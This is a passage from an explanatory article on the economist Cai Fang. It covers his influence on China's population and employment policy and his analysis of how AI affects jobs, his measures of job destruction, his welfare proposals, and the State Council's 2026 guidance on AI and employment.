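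### Cai's proposals and later policy

Cai and Lu called for a general two-child policy in 2015, and the Party's Central Committee approved one that October, which makes their call a promising example of Cai's influence. Cai had already published the article "Pay-Back Time for China's One-Child Policy" in 2007.

The Standing Committee, on which Cai sat, became involved only at the end of the process. On October 30 the national health and family-planning commission sent a draft amendment to the State Council, whose legal office consulted Party departments and local governments. After the State Council approved the text, Li Bin, the commission's head, presented it to the Standing Committee on December 21, according to the legislature's gazette. Li said the Party had changed the policy in response to a major change in China's population trends.

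Cai had been writing about this turn for years and had advised the family-planning commission before it merged with the health ministry. He may well have helped to persuade officials, but many demographers wanted the same change, and he voted after the Party had decided. The Standing Committee again followed a Party decision in August 2021, when it wrote a three-child policy into law. China Daily's *Law eases concerns for raising children* (2021) praised the committee for acting less than a month after the central decision. The law also called for financial, housing, education and employment measures to help families with three children.

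Employment policy also moved in a direction Cai had favored. The government's annual work report for 2019 was the first to treat "employment first" as part of macroeconomic policy, alongside fiscal and monetary policy. Cai explained the change to reporters on March 15, before the closing session of that year's NPC, in an interview that Kankanews published. He said policymakers had mainly watched economic growth and assumed that jobs would follow. The employment elasticity is the percentage increase in jobs that comes with 1% more output. Growth of 6% raises employment by 1.8% if the elasticity is 0.3, but by only 1.2% if it is 0.2. Because the elasticity changes as an economy develops, Cai thought the government should adjust policy based on employment.

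Cai regarded a surveyed urban unemployment rate of 5% as close to full employment. At that level, most of the unemployed either lack the skills employers want or are still looking for a suitable vacancy, so training and better job services help them more than stimulus does. On this reasoning, slower growth alone does not justify stimulus if unemployment stays near 5%. This fits his earlier argument that most of China's slowdown was structural.

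Cai had long wanted employment to have priority. His CV at RIETI lists an article with Wang Dewen, due to appear in 2010, titled "Employment Should Top Crisis Agenda". The new policy came nine years later, when slowing growth and a trade war that threatened jobs exporting to the United States gave leaders their own reasons to worry about employment. Cai supported the decision in his interview, but the interview doesn't show that he caused it.

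The government was slower to act on his call to give residents money. In May 2024, nine months later, Huang Yiping was still recommending cash handouts and better treatment of migrant workers, as Bloomberg's *PBOC Adviser Issues Rare Criticism of China's Economic Policies* (2024) reports. In a June speech translated by Pekingnology, Huang said the government was still clearly reluctant to give people money directly. Officials feared that handouts would encourage laziness or that people would save the money, and they were unsure how to distribute it and how much each group should get. Huang considered these technical problems that the government could overcome.

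Cai addressed the worry about laziness on July 28, 2024, at a closed meeting of the China Finance 40 Forum, an influential think tank. He began with a resolution the Party had just adopted, which promised inclusive public services and a safety net for those most in need, and used it to argue for higher basic pensions and more universal social security. As technology makes people change jobs more often, he said, officials will find it harder to tell who is lazy and who really needs help. They would not have to make that distinction under a system that covers everyone. Starting with the resolution meant Cai could present a large expansion of welfare as carrying out existing policy.

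In 2024 the government supported consumption partly through trade-in subsidies. Fourth-quarter sales of household appliances were more than 38% higher than a year earlier, according to CSIS's *Is Your Refrigerator Running?* But a family that replaces its refrigerator early will not need another for years, and CSIS expects social service reforms to have a more lasting effect on spending. Cai had called for such reforms in 2023. Hukou reform also moved slowly, and many city residents still lacked urban registration.

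## Views on artificial intelligence, jobs and income distribution

In July 2024, four months after leaving the monetary policy committee, Cai published *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, an essay that CSIS translated into English. After years of warning that China would run short of workers, he now warned that it could run short of jobs. He reasoned that AI models are expensive to build, so developers need paying customers and will find them mainly by helping companies employ fewer people. Earlier inventions had eventually created new jobs, but these usually went to people other than those who had lost the old ones, sometimes to a later generation.

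Cai has since written a book on the subject, *New Trends in China's Employment*. According to *Theorising AI's impact on China's employment future* (2026), a translation of the book's introduction, he now chairs the academic committee of the China Finance 40 Forum, where he defended universal welfare in 2024. He also sits on a World Bank advisory council on jobs.

### AI as a successor to farm migration

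Cai still wants China to adopt AI, because the productivity gains from farm-to-city migration are fading. In *拥抱人工智能须投资于人* ("Embracing AI Requires Investing in People"), a June 2026 article for the news outlet Yicai, he attributes 44.9% of the growth in output per worker between 1978 and 2015 to workers changing sectors, mostly by leaving farming. Surplus labor has since shrunk and this movement has slowed. Growth in output per worker fell from 10.7% a year in 2001–12 to 6.4% in 2012–25.

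Cai expects AI to move resources on a smaller scale, within and between companies. Software can help a company find the best use for its workers, machines and materials with less trial and error, and companies that do this well will take business from those that do not. In a speech at a macroeconomic forum in mid-2026, he said China needs to grow by about 4.4–4.8% a year over the next five years to meet its 2035 income goal. He thought AI could help sustain growth and start a new economic cycle.

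Cai recognizes a weakness in the comparison with migration. Farm workers who took factory jobs moved to much more productive work, whereas people who lose jobs to AI may move to less productive work. He already sees this pattern in the effects of earlier automation. Between 2005 and 2024, output per worker rose faster in industry than in services, but employment grew faster in services, by 2.3% a year compared with 1.0% in industry. He calls this a "reverse Kuznets process", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who described the normal movement toward more productive sectors. If AI makes leading companies more efficient but pushes displaced workers into low-productivity services, the whole economy gains much less than those companies do.

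### Job losses before productivity gains

At the Bund Summit in October 2026, Cai said that AI's effect on productivity would follow a J-curve, with a small dip or delay followed by a long rise. According to *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显，提前应对需把握关键窗口期* (亓, 2026), he explained that a company can use AI to cut staff at one stage of its work as soon as the software is good enough. Those workers lose their jobs right away, but productivity may not rise until the other stages have changed too, because the company's total output still depends on them.

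Cai expects AI to hurt young and older workers first. Employment rates in China are already lower at both ends of the age range. Young people often have good qualifications but little experience, while many people over 50 have less schooling and experience that is losing its value. In his mid-2026 speech, he said language models had reached average human skill in some fields, which devalues graduates' entry-level skills. In the June 2026 article that Pekingnology translated, he expects displacement to spread from average-skilled to highly skilled office work, and then to manual work as companies combine AI with robots.

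In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2024), Jia Peng and Du Yang, researchers at Cai's former institute, used a survey of Chinese urban workers and found that professional and technical staff were the most exposed to AI and manufacturing workers much less so. This gives some support to Cai's view that AI affects office work first. It fits his concern about older workers less well, because those with little schooling are less likely to hold the exposed jobs. They may instead have trouble learning to use AI, or finding new work after losing a job for some other reason.

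The last step in his argument concerns demand. A company can raise output per worker by cutting labor or by increasing output. Cutting labor is sensible for one company, but if most companies do it, many of their customers lose income. Raising output without cutting jobs helps only if someone buys the extra goods. By Cai's figures, household consumption was 39.9% of China's GDP in 2024, 8.2 percentage points below the average for upper-middle-income countries. AI could therefore worsen the weak demand that already worried him in a shrinking and aging population.

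### Measuring job destruction

Cai estimates how many urban jobs are destroyed each year by taking the government's count of new urban jobs, which he treats as a gross figure, and subtracting the net rise in urban employment. In 2024, official figures give 12.56 million new urban jobs, while urban employment rose by 3.13 million, from 470.32 million to 473.45 million, which implies that 9.43 million jobs were destroyed. The net rise equals 24.9% of the new jobs, the same share that Cai reports.

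In his June article, this share falls from about 100% before 2012 to 70.8% in 2019 and 15.0% in 2025. *人工智能如何对标高质量发展目标？*, a 2026 journal article on aligning AI with development goals, gives totals of 154 million urban jobs created and 53.62 million lost in 2013–2024. The trend looks alarming, but the same calculation for individual years shows large swings:

| Year | New urban jobs (millions) | Change in urban employment (millions) | Proxy for jobs destroyed (millions) |
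|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13.52 | +9.57 | 3.95 |
| 2022 | 12.06 | −8.42 | 20.48 |
| 2023 | 12.44 | +11.01 | 1.43 |
| 2024 | 12.56 | +3.13 | 9.43 |

By this measure, job destruction fell by more than 90% in 2023, the first full year after the launch of ChatGPT. The pandemic and the recovery explain the swing much better than technology does. More than a third of the losses in Cai's twelve-year total occurred in 2022.

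The proxy also counts people who leave urban work for reasons unrelated to automation, such as migrants who return to their villages and older people who stop working. Local officials are supposed to deduct formal retirements and deaths before they report new jobs, but many self-employed people and migrants never formally retire. As large generations reach old age and fewer young people replace them, urban employment would grow more slowly even without AI. Cai's own population research predicts this. He attributes the trend to changes in industry and to automation in general, and the proxy cannot isolate AI's share.

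In June 2026, Cai told 何 that AI was neither the only nor the largest shock to jobs, and that it was amplifying an existing mismatch between workers' skills and employers' needs (*数智中国丨“有活没人干、有人没活干”不能都怪AI*, 2026). In October he said the effect had not yet appeared in macroeconomic data anywhere, although hiring data showed early signs (Yicai Global, *AI's Impact on Employment Not Yet Seen in Global Economic Data*, 2026). He considers the time before the effect shows up in macroeconomic data a chance to prepare.

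AI has already done some damage in individual trades. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* quotes a part-time translator in Chengdu who says pay in the industry has fallen by more than half over several years. The translator has found extra work, at least for now, training an AI model to translate. Translation is one of the tasks language models do best, so what has happened to translators may indicate what other office workers will face, but it is little guide to total employment.

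Jia and Du thought AI was unlikely to have much effect on China's overall employment in the short term, because the effect also depends on the mix of jobs, the spread of the technology and the law. They wrote in 2024, when models were much weaker, but companies' slow adoption could still delay job losses, since a job that AI could do is safe as long as the employer doesn't use AI for it. In their 2026 review of research on AI and inequality, *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, Li Lixing and Wang Anqi of Peking University also stress adoption and call for better measures of it.

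Other economists are more pessimistic. In *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间* (2026), Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li extended a standard model of automation to include AI's ability to learn by itself, and found that this worsened the expected effect on employment. They propose gradually shortening the legal working week to share the remaining work among more people. Their result is theoretical, so it does not show that job losses have begun.

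Cai replies to the optimists that waiting for clear national data would leave too little time. He expects the damage to build unnoticed and then become visible suddenly. This is a good reason to prepare early, since training systems and pensions take years to change. It also makes his forecast hard to disprove, because if employment data stay stable, he can say the damage is not yet visible.

### The "economic singularity"

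Cai developed this warning in *防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”* ("Preventing an AI 'Economic Singularity'"), which *Beijing Daily* published on November 2, 2026. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects a "technological singularity" around 2045, when AI surpasses human intelligence and progress goes beyond what people can now understand. Cai's economic singularity is a turning point at which technology destroys jobs, worsens income distribution and suppresses demand. Zhou (2026), in *The Economic Singularity*, credits him with proposing the concept, but Cai himself takes the term from the American writer Steven Hill, who used it in a critique of the gig economy.

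Within this larger crisis, the "employment singularity" is the point at which conventional education no longer protects people's jobs. Cai bases the idea on a paradox described by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Machines are good at calculation and data analysis, which people find hard, but struggle with movement and social contact, which people find easy. Schools concentrate on the skills machines are good at, and AI keeps improving at these while further training brings people diminishing gains. Cai expects that, if schools don't change, AI will completely overtake conventional human skills some time after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He calls this the "Moravec turning point".

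Cai uses letters to describe the possible paths of employment. An L is a decline followed by a long flat stretch, as job destruction catches up with job creation. With good policy, a J follows, in which job creation again exceeds job destruction. Together they make a U, and the government's task is to keep the bottom of it short. In his June article, Cai had called the whole path a J, and in October he used the same letter for productivity. He gives no dates or job numbers for these paths, so they are scenarios rather than testable forecasts.

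Cai treats the technological singularity as inevitable but the economic one as avoidable. He recommends teaching workers to use AI, but calls this a stopgap that will help only some of them in the long run. He then wants schools to develop skills that complement AI, though he doubts that jobs shared between people and machines can employ everyone. In the longer term, he hopes that richer consumers will want more services that improve their lives, and that these services will create jobs. Moravec's paradox is less reassuring than it seems, because Cai also expects robots to take over much manual work. People's advantage would then come mainly from their social and emotional skills, and from customers who prefer dealing with a person.

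### What Cai means by "alignment"

AI researchers generally use "alignment" for the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Cai uses it more broadly, to mean fitting the development and use of AI to social and economic goals, especially employment. A customer-service model that does exactly what its owner wants is well aligned in the usual sense, but it may be badly aligned in Cai's if the owner uses it to dismiss staff who can't find other work.

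Cai borrows the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between "right" AI, which makes workers more capable, and "wrong" AI, which replaces them. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, a 2025 journal article, he argued that companies can raise productivity without cutting labor and that law and policy should encourage developers to help them do so. He wants industrial policy to use rewards and penalties for this purpose, but says he does not want to slow the technology down.

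In June 2026 Cai told 马 and 胡 (2026), in *数智中国丨AI浪潮下，一些大厂产生降本裁员“冲动”？*, that the government could hardly stop companies from using AI to cut staff and would do better to create more jobs elsewhere. This is compatible with subsidies for AI that helps workers, but the same model can help a junior accountant work faster or let the firm manage without one, and its developer may not know which will happen. Cai said in October that practical uses of AI would probably affect workers more than the underlying models. If so, the employer's decision, which he considers hardest to control, matters most.

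### Training, pay and social protection

Because alignment cannot save every job, Cai's main remedies protect workers who lose theirs. He wants training to become a much larger part of education and to continue throughout working life. In 2024 he also proposed free or compulsory schooling from age three or four, when children develop social and emotional skills most easily, and hukou reform so that migrants' children can live with their parents. He also argues that labor authorities need the technical ability to examine the algorithms that employers and platforms use to manage people, and that they must protect workers who have no regular employer.

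He would change three parts of the income system gradually:

- The minimum wage would move toward a living wage, which is enough to cover a worker's basic needs.
- The minimum living allowance, a benefit for poor households, would become easier to get and borrow from universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- The pension for rural residents and city residents without formal jobs would become a basic pension for all older people, equal and unconditional, with no contributions required.

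Cai also wants more jobs in services for which demand grows as people become richer, even if productivity there is hard to raise. His main example is care for children and old people. Robots could do some of the heavy and repetitive work while people provide the human contact, and families could pay for work that relatives, mostly women, now do for free. A carer can look after only so many people well, so pay tied strictly to individual productivity would fall behind pay elsewhere. Cai therefore wants to partly "decouple" pay from productivity and support these wages by redistributing gains from more productive industries. In 2024 he went further and suggested that a rich enough society could count an unpublished writer as employed and pay them through transfers.

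These proposals would be expensive, and Cai's June article gives no amounts. China has about 310 million people aged 60 or over. Paying each of them 1,000 yuan a month, for example, which is far more than most rural pensioners receive, would cost about 3.7 trillion yuan a year, a little under 3% of GDP in 2024. Existing pension spending would cover part of this. Officials who were reluctant to hand out cash in 2024 would probably object even more to a permanent commitment.

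Cai answered the financial objection in *人工智能时代的社会保障*, a 2025 paper on social security in the age of AI. He proposed to distribute first and let the resulting growth help pay, balancing the budget across generations instead of within each one. The state would also shift money from physical investment to people. He believes better protection would let households save less and spend more, which would support growth. The plan's weak point is timing, because on his own J-curve workers need help before AI has raised productivity. The government would therefore have to borrow or cut other spending during the worst years. Phasing in the benefits, as he suggests, reduces this problem but gives less protection to the workers who lose their jobs first.

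Cai still answers the fear that welfare makes people lazy with his 2024 argument for covering everyone. He adds that rich countries redistribute much more than China does. China's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, has stayed near 0.465 for years after taxes and benefits. Rich countries average a similar figure before taxes and benefits but less than 0.4 after them, which suggests that China has room to redistribute more.

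### The State Council's October 2026 guidance

On October 23, 2026, the State Council's General Office published guidance on AI and employment for ministries and local governments. According to Xinhua's summary, it has 18 main tasks in six areas. Much of it resembles what Cai had proposed. The government wants to train young people, migrant workers and the unemployed in AI, increase the number of service jobs, and act against employers whose algorithms discriminate or violate workers' privacy and right to rest. It also plans to steer innovation toward uses of AI that create jobs, which is close to Cai's idea of alignment.

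The government is much more cautious on social protection. It encourages gig workers and others without regular employers to join the contributory pension for urban employees, and it will extend a trial of injury insurance for them. The 18 task headings include no living wage, basic income or unconditional pension. The section on pay focuses on AI specialists and skilled workers, while Cai is more concerned with people whose skills are losing value.

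In other respects the government intervenes more directly than Cai recommended. Officials must assess the risk to jobs when they review certain AI projects that could displace many workers, and they are to control how widely and quickly AI is introduced in labor-intensive industries. The State Council also encourages companies, but does not require them, to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them find other work.

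Cai had published his proposals in the Party School's newspaper four months earlier, and the officials who drafted the guidance may well have read them. But the overlap does not show that he influenced the guidance, because it and his proposals both also draw on existing Party policy. Cai takes his definition of "investing in people", a phrase that also appears in the guidance, from an official study guide to the Party's proposals for the 2026–30 plan.

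The government also plans a special survey of how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates or replaces, and how demand for skills is changing, according to 证券时报's *事关AI，国务院办公厅重磅发布* (2026). Unlike Cai's proxy, such a survey could separate AI's effect from those of retirement and ordinary job changes.
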